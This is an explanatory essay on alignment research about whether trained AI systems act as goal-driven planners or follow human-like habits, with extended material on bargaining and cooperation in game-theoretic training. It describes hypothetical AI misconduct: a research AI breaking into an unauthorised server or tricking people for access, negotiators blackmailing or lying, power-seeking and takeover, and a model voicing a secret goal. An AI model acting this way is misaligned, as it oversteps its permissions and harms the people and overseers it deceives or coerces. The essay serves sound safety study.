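In a written dialogue, *Context-dependent consequentialism*, alignment researchers Jeremy Gillen and Matt MacDermott debated whether learners keep habits tied to particular situations. Their test case is an AI that can carry out a six-month machine learning project. They agree that it must be able to set an objective, divide it into smaller ones, test its ideas and revise its plans. The question is whether, if it ran short of computing power, it would break into a server that it had no permission to use.

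In the route Gillen described, the AI realises it needs more computing power and looks for sources. When it finds the server, it searches for passwords, asks people for access, tries to trick them into giving it, or exploits a program it is allowed to run. If this fails, it looks elsewhere or finds a way to manage without. They settled on asking whether the AI would tend to do this, rather than whether it could.

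MacDermott thinks a highly capable system must be good at pursuing goals, but that its goals can depend on the context. He doesn't think it needs one fixed goal that it pursues everywhere, which he considers far more dangerous. Gillen first took him to be describing a planner with a list of forbidden strategies. Gillen said such a system could exist and be stable, but that getting the prohibitions into it would be about as hard as getting the right goal into it.

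MacDermott meant that an AI that learned research by imitating people might combine their tactics in new ways without ever thinking of taking over a server, so it would not need a rule against doing so.

He added that a system can be consequentialist in some domains and not in others. It might choose chess moves by looking ahead and choose jokes by repeating ones it has heard. An AI could therefore have broad knowledge without using all of it to pursue its goals. For example, it could know exactly how to break into the server but not use that knowledge in its research plans. MacDermott imagined developers training a knowledgeable model further on research. The model would pick up some bad strategies, and the developers would catch only some of them. The result could be superhumanly useful without searching everything it knows for ways to reach its goal.

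Gillen accepted the two axes for weak systems but thought they converge as systems become more general. Researchers constantly notice that they lack something, find it and use it in their plans, so he argued that an AI that does research well must have practised this in thousands of forms. He thought it would be strange if such an AI could search for missing knowledge in the outside world but couldn't recall what it already knows about servers. He granted that this gap is possible, but thought a skill with gaps like that probably wouldn't be good enough to produce the new discoveries they were assuming.

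MacDermott replied that systems seem to get more capable by storing more useful computation. For example, a chess program with better learned estimates plays better even if it searches the same way. Gillen answered that stored plans help least when an obstacle is completely new. He thought the language models of the time mostly couldn't plan around such obstacles, and pointed to their mistakes on easy versions of familiar riddles. He allowed that models like OpenAI's o1, which write out their reasoning, might learn to do it. He argued that if many small habits combine into planning that still works when obstacles are new, we should predict the system's behaviour as we would a planner's.

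Gillen's best argument compares the break-in with the rest of the project. He claimed that in any truly novel six-month project, he could find more than ten parts that lie further from the training data than the break-in does, so the break-in's unfamiliarity won't stop an AI that can handle those parts. MacDermott couldn't refute this. Gillen admitted that he had no definition of "different" from the training data, and later argued that with enough varied training the exact measure wouldn't matter much.

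The comparison strongly supports the claim that the AI could find the route, but gives less reason to think the AI would take it. Researchers often run short of computing power, and they usually apply for more or make the experiment smaller. If the situation is as ordinary as Gillen believes, the AI probably has a stored response to it and may never look for another. His argument is stronger when the ordinary responses have failed.

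MacDermott also doubted that learners acquire a general skill of retrieving knowledge so easily. A language model may be able to name Tom Cruise's mother but not Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son, although both answers rest on the same fact. Gillen agreed that some knowledge is harder to retrieve, but he thought that methods of searching for it, such as thinking of a hundred related things, work on any subject.

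MacDermott then offered three thought experiments about training a competent planner to have other tendencies:

- Developers train it to answer "blah" whenever the prompt contains "blah". He was over 80 percent confident that it would usually bypass its planning in those cases. Gillen was unsure at first, but came to agree for a single word.
- They train it never to use the letter "g" in its written reasoning. MacDermott expected it to use fewer research methods with a "g" in their names, without ever weighing the letter against its goal. Gillen thought it would work around the restriction whenever a problem had only one solution.
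- They reward it for doing research in the style of the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. MacDermott expected it to overlook some effective strategies. Gillen replied that after six months it might notice which ideas it never had, and practise having them.

If an AI negotiator notices that its habit of never bluffing loses it deals, it may treat the habit as a defect and correct it, as could happen with the research style. Gillen thought a tendency would be much more robust if the system held it as something like a goal.

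Gillen and MacDermott published their dialogue unfinished. By then Gillen had agreed that many things besides goals shape what a trained system does, but he expected the system's general problem-solving to override them often. MacDermott expected these influences to carry over to new situations. They hadn't settled how to measure distance from the training data, or whether a system must plan internally to behave like a planner. They also didn't get to whether such habits would survive the AI's reflection on them.

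### What each side predicts

Both sides expect a research AI to plan well within research, so its success there isn't evidence for one view over the other. They predict different behavior when the situation changes.

| Change in the situation | If situation-bound habits dominate | If general planning dominates |
|---|---|---|
| A familiar obstacle comes up and the usual solutions are available | The system uses a usual solution | It uses whatever works best for its goal, permitted or not |
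| The usual solutions all fail | It repeats them, gives up or reports the problem | It keeps looking and eventually tries routes like the break-in |
| A practised tactic stops paying | It continues for a while | It stops once it sees the results |
| The wording or setting changes but the payoffs don't | Its behaviour often changes | Its behaviour mostly stays the same |
| Developers train it on harder and more varied problems | It takes unauthorised routes mainly where training rewarded similar ones | It takes them in more and more kinds of situation, including ones unlike any that training rewarded |

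A single break-in wouldn't refute MacDermott, because he expects some bad strategies to survive training, and a model could also have copied the strategy from human writing. It would be stronger evidence against him if a system got past many different new obstacles in ways unlike anything in its training. As Gillen pointed out, showing this requires knowing a lot about the system's history. A refusal to break in is also weak evidence unless the system needed the server and knew how to get in. Even then, it may have refused because it calculated that someone would catch it.

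A comparable test for bargaining would give a negotiating AI a secret about the other side, such as a hidden debt, and have that side reject every reasonable offer. If the AI acts mainly from habit, it would probably make another offer or walk away, unless its training rewarded something like blackmail. If it relies mainly on general planning to pursue profit, it would probably consider threatening to reveal the debt, and make the threat more often when it is likely to work.

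## The case that systems trained on human writing take over human character and norms

A pretrained language model can portray honest merchants, blackmailers and people who can't say no. Marks and colleagues think this largely determines how the finished system behaves. Under their *persona selection model*, post-training selects and refines one of these characters (*personas*), the "Assistant" who answers the user, and in new situations the system does roughly what that character would do. They don't claim the idea is new, since other researchers had been discussing it since 2022.

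### How training selects a character

Suppose a model is learning to sell used machines. In one training example, a buyer asks whether the machine has ever broken down, and the reply is a truthful yes. Marks and colleagues predict the example's effect on the model by asking what sort of character would give that reply. Training on it should make the Assistant more like that sort of character.

The strictest version of the idea treats each training example as evidence, in the sense of probability theory, about who the Assistant is. If *x* is the question, *y* the reply and *c* a character the model can portray, then

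P(*c* | *x*, *y*) ∝ P(*y* | *x*, *c*) × P(*c*)

So a character gains weight if it was likelier than the others to give that reply. With invented numbers for three characters:

| Character | Weight before | Chance of a truthful yes | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest dealer | 40% | 90% | 72% |
| Sharp dealer | 50% | 10% | 10% |
| Pushover | 10% | 90% | 18% |

Now suppose the model gets a better offer after promising the machine to someone else. Say the honest dealer would keep such a promise 95 percent of the time, the sharp dealer 20 percent, and the pushover, who tends to give in to whoever asked last, 50 percent. The mixture of characters would keep it 53 percent of the time before the training example and 79 percent afterwards, even though the example didn't involve promises. A single real example would change a model far less.

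Training on truthful answers also makes a model more likely to take on the character of a pushover, because people who tell a buyer everything answer truthfully too. A developer who wants an honest negotiator that doesn't give in therefore needs examples that distinguish it from a pushover, such as one in which the model declines to reveal its lowest acceptable price.

How the model declines also matters. It can keep confidential instructions secret by pretending not to know of any or by admitting that it can't disclose them. Both work, but Marks and colleagues predict that training on the pretence makes the Assistant more willing to lie. By the same reasoning, a negotiator should learn to say "I can't tell you my limit" rather than "I have no limit".

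Context can change what an action implies about character. Marks and colleagues point out that praising a child for bullying teaches the child to be a bully, but if the bullying is a part in a school play, the child learns to act. Training a model to bluff at poker should likewise do little to make it lie to customers, because honest people also bluff at poker.

### Where conduct should spread

Given the same training example, shard theory makes a different prediction. If training strengthens separate habits, the model should become more truthful when buyers ask about breakdowns and in situations that activate similar computations, but there is no particular reason for it to become better at keeping promises. If training selects a character, the model should also do the other things an honest dealer would do, even in tasks that look nothing like a sale. But it should not become less willing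 to bluff in poker, even though bluffing about cards resembles lying about a gearbox.

The two views are harder to tell apart if a character is itself one very broad habit that almost every conversation activates. But they still differ on the effects of narrow training. In experiments, models trained to write insecure code became malicious in unrelated conversations, which fits persona selection much better.

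Marks and colleagues also point to behaviour that post-training would not obviously produce. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes expresses panic while playing Pokémon, and its reasoning seems to get worse when it does. Rewarding a system for winning wouldn't teach it to express panic, but a model that portrays a person under pressure might well express it. In another case, researchers wrote the start of Claude Opus 4's private reasoning, a remark about not revealing its secret goal. The model continued that the goal was making paperclips, the stock example of a runaway AI's goal. It probably learned this answer from stories about AI.

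Evidence also comes from inside the networks. Some features respond to sycophancy or secrecy when people display them in ordinary text. When researchers activate these features artificially, the Assistant becomes sycophantic or secretive. Marks and colleagues caution that features left over from pretraining may be easier to interpret than new ones, which would lead researchers to overestimate how common the leftover features are.

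This is good evidence that developers build the Assistant largely from human material, but weaker evidence about bargaining, because much of it concerns mood and self-description. A system could show human-like panic and still choose its offers by expected profit.

Marks and colleagues themselves think the strict probabilistic version goes somewhat too far. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a text in which a user flips a coin to decide between two tasks, a harmless dice problem if it lands heads and a plan for poisoning a city's water if it lands tails. The model had to continue the user's words, not the Assistant's. It wrote "heads" 88 percent of the time and "tails" 1 percent. Over 50 variants of the experiment, the pretrained model it was built from typically gave both outcomes about even odds. Post-training had evidently changed more than which character speaks as the Assistant.

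### Amodei's argument against a single goal

Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), uses the same account to dispute a standard argument for expecting AI catastrophe. The argument is that a model trained on many different tasks will find that power helps with nearly all of them, and so will learn to seek power in general. He objects that people mistake this vague argument about incentives for proof, and that it assumes a model with one narrow goal. His account and that of Marks and colleagues both come from Anthropic, so neither is independent support for the other.

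He adds that post-training can teach a model how to carry out a task, so it doesn't have to work out the steps from the goal. In bargaining, a model that has learned how a reputable agent conducts a sale will disclose defects, make an offer and put the agreement in writing. It may never consider a threat, because threats aren't part of how such an agent works.

Amodei thinks human-like systems could still be dangerous. In his view, a model could be power-hungry just because it has adopted a power-hungry personality, much as some people enjoy the idea of being an evil mastermind more than the mastermind's goals. It could also take moral ideas to extremes, or conclude that it is in a video game where the goal is to defeat all other players. The video game case is a particular problem in negotiation. If an honest character may bluff at poker, then a model that mistakes a real negotiation for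 a game can deceive people without any change in its character.

Anthropic responds by giving the model a good character to adopt. It trains Claude on a "constitution", a document that mostly explains values and describes the kind of person Claude should be, instead of listing forbidden acts. Amodei finds that training character generalises surprisingly well, though he says nobody can be sure it will hold in new situations. Marks and colleagues cite an experiment that supports the general approach. Adding more descriptions of well-behaved AIs to the pretraining text made the resulting assistant behave better, and adding more descriptions of malign AIs made it behave worse.

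### Could an imitator turn into a dangerous planner?

All this would be little comfort if learning to imitate people produced a hidden planner with aims of its own. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue that this is very unlikely. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people would accept human extinction if they had such control. A system that did both would be an extremely poor imitation of a person, but training pushes an imitator towards being indistinguishable from one.

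Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, has argued that a system able to simulate people planning must itself be able to plan. Cohen and Hutter reply that people plan in a rather lazy way, and that an imitator needs to reproduce only that kind of planning, not the kind that considers seizing every available resource.

They also distinguish making a plan from carrying it out. A model predicting the next line of a blackmailer's letter may work out which threat would frighten the victim most, because the blackmailer would, but it uses the answer only to predict his next sentence. The planning routine has no goal of its own to pursue through the letter.

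Another worry is that an agent inside the network might imitate people throughout training and pursue its own goal afterwards. Some other part of the network would then have to predict what a person would do, and the agent's only useful role during training would be to approve the prediction. Cohen and Hutter argue that this role takes no intelligence, so training should replace the agent with something simpler. They don't consider the argument conclusive, since it depends partly on how the network is built.

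Their conclusion is about human extinction and doesn't cover ordinary wrongdoing. A perfect imitator of human negotiators would lie and threaten as often as they do. If somebody connects the system writing the blackmailer's letter to an email account, the victim gets a real threat, whether or not anything in the system wanted to send it.

One reader objected that we have no data on what people would do if they suddenly acquired the power to dominate everyone else. Some surely would use it, so the fact that nobody has yet dominated everyone is weak evidence of how an imitator with that power would act. This objection seems right, and it applies to less extreme cases too, since the negotiators in the historical record mostly had courts, rivals or relatives to worry about. But it weakens the claim about extinction less, because even people who seize power usually want others alive to rule over.

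A bigger limitation is that the argument covers only systems that imitate. Cohen and Hutter think that reinforcement learning agents that plan over the long term are dangerous. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do*, describe all the leading language models as reinforcement learning agents that a penalty keeps close to a purely predictive model. Such training makes the following quantity as large as possible:

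E[R] − β × Σ π(*a*) log(π(*a*) / *b*(*a*))

R is the reward, π(*a*) is the probability that the agent takes action *a*, and *b*(*a*) is the probability the predictive model assigns to that action. The number β sets the strength of the penalty for departing from the prediction.

Cohen and colleagues show that this penalty doesn't reliably control an advanced agent when the predictive model has learned about a trustworthy person by Bayesian inference (updating probabilities on evidence). One way it could fail is by shrinking in unfamiliar situations. If the predictive model gives an invented rival bid a 1 in 1,000 chance, an agent that always invents one incurs a penalty of β times log 1,000, or about 6.9β. In an unfamiliar kind of deal, the model has less evidence for ruling anything out. If it gives the lie a 1 in 10 chance, the penalty falls to about 2.3β. The penalty would then do least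 to keep the agent close to human conduct in new situations, where there is also the least experience to show what it will do.

### Oaths, fair shares and the historical record

Daniel Kokotajlo's version of the argument is about human norms more than human character. He suspects that no simple decision procedure does well when many different agents deal with one another over a long time and can learn about each other and make binding commitments. In the discussion of his post on commitment races, he wrote that the best 10% of human bargainers might beat any simple procedure, and that perhaps even the top 90% would.

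He therefore looks to the human record of oaths and fair shares. In some cultures anyone could swear an oath, and those who broke one lost a lot of status. Ideas of fairness let people with different interests agree without rewarding whoever makes the most aggressive demand. We can also learn from history how well these ideas worked when the parties came from different cultures and disagreed about what was fair.

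Kokotajlo also described a defence that an agent might learn, in which it checks each action beforehand and rules out any that would let somebody exploit it. A cleverer opponent could look for forms of exploitation that the check doesn't recognise. The agent could respond by treating any suspiciously tailored offer as exploitation, but it would then probably turn down some good deals.

Such defences also protect agents that lack them. In the ultimatum game with 10 units, suppose a share *r* of responders refuse anything under 4, and a proposer can't tell which responders these are. A proposer that commits to a 9–1 split earns 9 × (1 − *r*) on average, while one that offers 4 always earns 6. Once more than a third of responders have learned to refuse low offers, the aggressive commitment earns less than offering 4. This is why Kokotajlo expects agents who understand commitment races to move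 away from narrow consequentialism.

The calculation assumes that proposers respond to *r*. Another participant in the discussion pointed out that they might not, since a proposer can reason that compromise loses bargaining power and commit to not being fair. Kokotajlo conceded that refusing to give in stops others from profiting by hurting you but doesn't stop them from doing so. He suspected that some asymmetries favour fairness over brinkmanship, but he wasn't confident that they were strong enough to solve the problem.

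A more basic objection is that people handle threats badly, and an AI that learns from them or defers to them may do no better. People give in to empty threats, as do the heroes of popular films, and governments negotiate with terrorists fairly often. The participant who raised this objection added that future threats may be unlike anything in human experience, which would make human intuitions even less reliable. The damage could also be greater, because today's exploiters have to keep their victims alive and reasonably content to benefit from their work. Someone with a credible threat against a civilisation could demand that it build an AI that serves the exploiter and then hand over control.

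Kokotajlo agreed that people are pretty bad at this, but said that society still mostly functions. Most people would probably pay a ransom for a kidnapped relative, yet kidnapping isn't a major problem in most places because governments suppress it. If AI systems were only as good at this as people are, he expected them to squabble, perhaps fight sometimes, and eventually set up norms and a stable government.

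He also distinguished deferring to people from learning from them. Systems that defer to people on how to handle threats will do about as well as people do, and he thought this scenario might account for most of the risk of really nasty conflict. Systems that learn from people could in principle do better than their teachers, depending on how they learn. That seems plausible, because history records what happened to people after they gave in to threats. A model might use that record if it portrays an unusually wise negotiator, but not if it simply reproduces the most common human response.

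The kidnapping example is less reassuring than Kokotajlo makes it sound. By his own account, people who pay ransoms are individually easy to exploit, and police and courts protect them. A model can learn from human writing to respond as those people do, but its training doesn't give it the same protection. AI systems that bargain with one another would need institutions of their own, or much firmer dispositions than most people have.

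Human writing also contains little about some of the situations AI systems will face. Marks and colleagues note that fiction rarely portrays characters who coordinate with many copies of themselves, and recommend deliberately adding such characters to the training data. Human writing also has little about bargaining with an opponent who can read your code.

### Strange drives behind human behaviour

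Marks and colleagues leave open whether the Assistant's character explains everything the system does. At one extreme, the network is a neutral simulator, and only the characters it simulates have goals. At the other, the network is like an alien creature that plays the Assistant for its own reasons and might one day stop.

Marks and colleagues also describe a possibility in between, where post-training produces a simple mechanism for switching characters. A negotiating system rewarded for getting signatures might present a stern expert to one buyer and an apologetic junior to another, depending on which character is more likely to get that buyer to sign. Each character would behave as such a person does, without trying to manipulate anyone, but the system as a whole would still be pursuing signatures. They expect such a mechanism to be crude, with a goal that is easy to guess from the training.

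In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith considers the possibility that AIs will have more alien motivations. He is responding to a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that training leaves an AI with a mix of strange drives that happened to earn reward. They expect a superintelligence with such drives to take over the world and turn it into something worthless to us.

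Carlsmith doubts that training must give AI systems strange drives. Evolution couldn't aim human motivation directly at passing on genes, because people had no such concept until recently. A language model, by contrast, learns what honesty and helpfulness mean very early in training. This makes these concepts more likely to shape its motivations, though it could also understand them and not care about them. He also notes that when current models misbehave, it is mostly for reasons a person can recognise, such as finishing a task or being helpful.

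But he still finds it quite plausible that fully understanding today's systems would reveal very alien motivations, and he says some models' written reasoning gives him a creepy impression of a strange mind.

Carlsmith's main argument is that safety doesn't require getting every motivation right. If an AI will reshape the future to fit its long-term goals, even a small error in those goals could be disastrous. He would rather build systems that follow instructions and reject dangerous options because of what those options are. Such a system refuses to lie, even when refusing will lead it to tell five lies later. Its concept of lying can differ from ours in odd cases, as long as the system correctly identifies lies in the dangerous situations it actually meets. Carlsmith compares this to image recognition systems, which make mistakes no human would make but are still reliable enough to use.

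A negotiator of this kind would refuse to blackmail a buyer because it recognises the message as blackmail, even if it has no human sense of shame. But people will also want it to pursue difficult long-term results, so it may exploit gaps in its concept of blackmail, just as a planner that values honesty may exploit gaps in its concept of honesty. Carlsmith accepts that this tension exists, and thinks that the stranger an AI's motivations are, the harder it is for people to predict how they will apply in a new case. He is more hopeful than Yudkowsky and Soares that the approach could work, but considers it extremely dangerous to depend on alien drives to keep smarter-than-human systems from seizing power. If people do depend on such drives, he wants them to do so only briefly.

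## How bargaining and commitment habits form in training

After reinforcement learning, a responder in the ultimatum game can still refuse low offers, even though accepting any offer above zero earns more at the moment of choice. This happens because refusing a low offer loses little reward, and training corrects small losses much more slowly than large ones.

### Why refusals survive

Suppose many proposers and responders split 10 units in anonymous rounds and learn from their results. For simplicity, proposers offer either 5 units or 1 and keep the rest. Some responders accept both offers, and others refuse the 1.

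1. A refused offer costs the responder 1 unit. It costs the proposer 5, because the responder would have accepted an even split.
2. Proposers therefore lose more from each refusal and learn faster. If more than four ninths of responders refuse, the low offer earns less than 5 on average, and proposers gradually give it up.
3. Low offers become rare. Once they come in only 2 rounds of 100, the habit of refusing them costs a responder 0.02 units a round.
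4. With so little at stake, training barely weakens the habit, and the habit keeps proposers from going back to low offers.

Gale, Binmore and Samuelson (1995), in *Learning To Be Imperfect*, simulated this process in large populations of learners. They used the replicator equation, in which the share of learners using a strategy grows when that strategy earns more than the average and shrinks when it earns less. In the example above, let *r* be the share of responders who refuse the low offer and *s* the share of proposers who make it. The equation then gives

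d*r*/d*t* = −*r*(1 − *r*)*s*

d*s*/d*t* = *s*(1 − *s*)(4 − 9*r*)

The first line contains the factor *s*, so the pressure on refusers disappears along with the low offers. If 60 percent of responders refuse at the start and 2 percent of offers are low, the low offers die out before the share of refusers falls by half a percentage point. But if more than about 36 percent of offers are low at the start, the share of refusers falls below four ninths while low offers are still common, so low offers then spread and refusing dies out.

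Gale and colleagues gave their learners 40 units to divide and let proposers offer any whole number from 1 to 40. Each responder had a minimum acceptable offer. When all strategies started out equally common, proposers ended up offering 9 units.

That result might have depended on low offers disappearing completely, so the simulations also included errors. In every period, a small fraction of learners mistook the game for another one and adopted a random strategy. When the proposers' error rate was fixed at 1 percent, the most common offer depended on how often the responders erred.

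| Responders' error rate | Most common final offer, out of 40 |
|---|---|
| 10% | 9 |
| 1% | 7 |
| 0.1% | 3 |
| 0.01% | 1 |

Errors by proposers keep low offers coming, which wears down the habit of refusing, while errors by responders produce new refusers. Gale and colleagues argued that responders would err more often, since people pay less attention when less is at stake, and a responder facing low offers has little to lose. When they made error rates depend on the stakes, responders erred two to three and a half times as often as proposers, and the offer settled at 9 in every run they listed. They cautioned against reading much into the 9, because a different pattern of errors gives a different number.

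Exploration in reinforcement learning has a similar effect to these errors, because a learner tries actions at random to find out what reward they bring. If the proposers in a training environment explore a lot and the responders explore little, the responders will probably learn to accept any offer.

### A habit that survives or a habit that pays

Akdeniz and van Veelen (2021) argue in *Evolution and the ultimatum game* that the errors themselves produce much of this result. The average demand of a random strategy is about 20 units out of 40, far above the level selection favors, so errors mostly push offers and demands up. When they let each error move a strategy only a few steps, reaching the same offers required a much higher error rate. This objection matters for neural networks, which also change in small steps.

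Akdeniz and van Veelen also object that models like this predict that responders who accept anything are the most common and that each higher minimum is rarer than the one below it, which laboratory data don't show. They think a successful explanation must include a real benefit from refusing. In their model of commitment, proposers can sometimes find out how little a responder will take, so a responder who accepts less also receives less.

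The benefit of refusing low offers depends on what proposers know in the AI's training environment. For example, a responder that refuses anything under 4 out of 10 does better than one that accepts everything if more than a quarter of proposers know its rule and offer 4, while the rest offer 1. If the environment hides the players' identities and past conduct, refusing doesn't help the responder in this way, and the habit can at best survive training.

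A habit of refusing low offers survives learning only if it is there at the start. In simulations by Gale and colleagues, when every responder initially insisted on 5 units out of 40, the final offer was usually 5, and when every responder initially accepted 1, it was 1. They suggest that people bring their starting habits from everyday bargaining, where refusing a poor offer can protect a reputation or leave time to look for a better offer. A language model gets its starting habits from human writing, so pretraining can determine the outcome of post-training even where reward favours accepting.

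A responder that still refuses an offer of 1 is not a narrow consequentialist, even though training rewarded it only for results. If low offers become common again and training continues, the habit weakens because the responder again loses a unit with each refusal.

### From mutual defection to reciprocity

In social dilemmas, by contrast, good conduct keeps lowering a learner's own reward. In the standard prisoner's dilemma, two players who cooperate get 3 each, and two who defect get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Suppose the partner cooperates with probability *p*. Cooperating earns 3*p* on average and defecting earns 5*p* + (1 − *p*), which is 1 + *p* more. A learner that treats its partner as a fixed part of the environment therefore always learns to defect more, and so does the partner, so they end up with 1 each.

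Repeating the game can change this, but only if a player reciprocates. Against a partner playing tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move, ten rounds of cooperation score 30 points and ten rounds of defection score 14. When two learners begin by acting at random, neither one's moves depend on what the other did. Cooperating therefore doesn't make the other more likely to cooperate later, and both learn to defect before either has learned to reciprocate.

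Foerster and colleagues proposed a way out in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2018), usually called LOLA. Write θ₁ and θ₂ for the connection strengths of two learners, and V₁ and V₂ for their expected total rewards. An independent learner changes θ₁ in the direction that most increases V₁(θ₁, θ₂). A LOLA learner instead increases

V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + η ∇<sub>θ₂</sub> V₂(θ₁, θ₂))

The added term predicts how the partner's next step of learning will change θ₂, where η is the size of that step. This lets the learner take into account that returning cooperation teaches its partner to cooperate. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two LOLA learners learned to play much like tit-for-tat, whereas independent learners mostly defected.

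The formula gives no value to cooperation itself. If the partner is a simple learner that can be taught to give in, the formula favours teaching it to do so. When two learners try to shape each other, the one that adapts more slowly gains an advantage, which resembles the problem of a commitment race.

*Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* used small networks that had not been trained on human text. Language models, by contrast, have already been trained on a great deal of writing about trust and fair dealing. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) tested whether this keeps them cooperative. The models began with cooperative tendencies, but after standard reinforcement learning in social dilemmas they behaved opportunistically and could exploit even advanced models.

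The same work then trained models with Advantage Alignment, a later relative of LOLA. An action's advantage is how much better its result is than the agent's usual result. Roughly, the method makes actions that also benefit the learner's partner more likely when the game has gone well for the learner so far, and less likely when it has gone badly. This builds a form of reciprocity into the training rule. A further change, estimating advantages by comparing games within a group, made the method practical for large models.

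In three two-player dilemmas, models trained this way earned more in total and still resisted exploitation by greedy partners. One of them, Trust-and-Split, requires players to communicate in ordinary language to do well together.

This is evidence for Byrnes's view that reinforcement learning can wear away the decency a model has learned from people. But the outcome also depends on how training treats the other learners. Models that started with similar habits became opportunists under one training method and reciprocators under another. We can't tell from either outcome whether the reciprocators would keep cooperating once nobody could reciprocate.

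The order of the games may matter too. In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025), agents went through a sequence that began with games in which defection is the stable outcome. Their payoffs were over 27 percent lower than those of agents that had skipped the sequence, apparently because the sequence had made them too pessimistic about cooperation.

### Which negotiators training would reward

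*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition that shows which habits would earn reward in negotiations that, like real ones, take place in words and can end without a deal. 278 people from over 40 countries wrote instructions for AI negotiators, which held 180,098 negotiations with one another over chairs, tables, rental contracts and jobs. Another language model scored each set of instructions for warmth, such as friendliness and empathy, and for dominance, such as firmness and forcefulness.

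Warm agents reached agreement more often. They earned more points than cold agents across all negotiations, but fewer in those that ended in a deal. Dominant agents got better terms when they reached a deal, but their negotiations were more likely to end in deadlock.

How a developer scores negotiations could determine which habit a model learns. Suppose a warm negotiator closes 90 percent of its deals and earns 4 from each, while a dominant one closes 60 percent and earns 5. If training counts failed negotiations as zero, the warm one averages 3.6 and the dominant one 3. If the developer trains only on completed deals, the dominant one averages 5 and the warm one 4. These numbers are invented, but the pattern matches what Vaccaro and colleagues found. They changed the agents' behavior with instructions, not training, so whether a model would learn either habit from such rewards remains untested.

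### Conventions that fail with strangers

Agents that cooperate well with their training partners can fail to cooperate with other partners. For example, one pair of agents might learn to split every gain of 10 units equally, while another pair learns to give 7 to whoever contributed more and 3 to the other. Both pairs earn 10 units in every round, and neither has a reason to change.

When an agent from the first pair plays one from the second, each names the share it wants, and both get nothing if the demands add up to more than 10. If the agent from the second pair brought more, it asks for 7 and the other asks for 5, so both get nothing. If it brought less, it asks for 3 and the other still asks for 5, so they agree but leave 2 units unclaimed. If both cases are equally likely, the two agents together average only 4 units a round.

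Stastny and colleagues called this problem "normative disagreement" in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (2021). They found that learning methods designed to produce cooperation could still fail when partners had trained separately and a game offered several reasonable ways to share the gains. Reciprocity can make this worse, because an agent that has learned to punish defection may treat the demand for 7 as defection and retaliate, while its partner sees the retaliation as unprovoked.

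They proposed agents that accept several norms and adopt their partner's if it is one of those. This increased cooperation considerably, but it also made the agents easier to exploit. For example, an agent that accepts either an equal split or a split by contribution will lose out to a partner that always invokes whichever rule currently gives that partner more. An agent that accepts fewer norms is safer from such partners but will fail to agree with more of the honest ones.

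Language models may have less trouble with this than agents that learned from scratch, because they learned from much the same human writing. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026), models from different companies played one another in various games. Their average bargaining demands ranged from 32 to 51 percent of the total, so most pairs could agree. But an even split is the obvious answer when two players are in the same position. A shared culture helps less when one party did more of the work and the other took more of the risk, because people regularly disagree about such cases.

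### When others can predict the policy

An AI's partner may know far more about it than a human partner could, for example by having a copy of the same model or a long record of the AI's behavior. Such a partner can respond to the AI's policy before the AI has acted, and some common training methods handle this badly.

Suppose one program sells goods to another, and both act at the same moment. The buyer can predict the seller's policy but not each act. If the seller delivers with probability *p*, the buyer pays 10 units with probability *p*. Delivery costs the seller 3 units. The seller therefore earns 7 units a round if it always delivers and nothing if it never does.

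Now suppose the seller learns by recording what each action has earned and choosing the better one more often. On average, it earns 10*p* − 3 when it delivers and 10*p* when it doesn't. Withholding the goods always earns 3 more in its records, so the seller delivers less and less. The buyer predicts this and pays less and less. The seller ends up never delivering and earning nothing, even though each step of its learning followed the evidence it had.

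Bell and colleagues analysed learners of this type in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (2021), whose title refers to Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in which someone has predicted your choice before you make it. They proved that such a learner can settle only on a *ratifiable* policy, one whose every action is best given that others have already predicted the policy. The seller's only ratifiable policy is never to deliver.

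In some environments, the learner may never settle on a policy. For example, a guard might have to choose which of two warehouses to protect while a thief predicts which one he is more likely to choose. Whenever the guard comes to favour one warehouse, the thief turns to the other, so protecting that one starts to look better.

The seller would learn to deliver if the buyer could predict each individual act, because delivering would then earn 7 and withholding would earn nothing. It would also learn to deliver if developers compared whole policies, for example by running one copy that always delivers and another that never does, and keeping the one that earns more. Developers do something like this when they choose between finished versions of a model, but most of a model's training adjusts it action by action.

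This is an example of Kokotajlo's worry that training might reward narrow consequentialism. The seller learned to ignore its promises and reputation, without being told to, because the training method gave it credit for what followed each action but not for what its policy had led others to do beforehand.

### Twenty-five models play thirty-eight games

Affonso, a researcher at Oklahoma State University, measured the habits of commercial language models. In the survey, 25 models from seven companies made 826,990 decisions over 51,906 trials of 38 games, including dilemmas, auctions, bargaining and Chicken. Each move had a neutral letter instead of a name like "cooperate", and the instructions stated the number of rounds.

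The models coordinated and thought ahead about equally well, but their cooperation rates varied widely. Averaged over ten games, these rates ranged from 1.5 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

The last round of a ten-round game is the most informative about narrow consequentialism. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting in that round earns more whatever the other player does, and there is no later round in which to punish it. The table gives cooperation rates in percent.

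| Model | Round 1 | Round 9 | Round 10 | After the other cooperated | After the other defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 | 55.6 | 56.9 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 | 60.9 | 32.2 | 88.7 | 8.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.9 | 54.1 | 0 | 77.5 | 2.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.7 | 47.1 | 1.5 | 72.2 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.4 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 2.1 | 1.0 |

Claude Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 cooperated in 56 to 59 percent of last rounds. Affonso suggests that these models value cooperation for its own sake, but adds that they may not tend to reason backwards from the end of the game. However, the last round takes very little reasoning, since a player only has to notice that defecting gives a higher payoff.

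The 57 percent figure for Opus 4.6 probably reflects how its opponents had played more than indecision. The model nearly always cooperated after the other player had cooperated and almost never after a defection, and it probably kept this habit to the end. Its opponents were scripted programs, many of which defected often.

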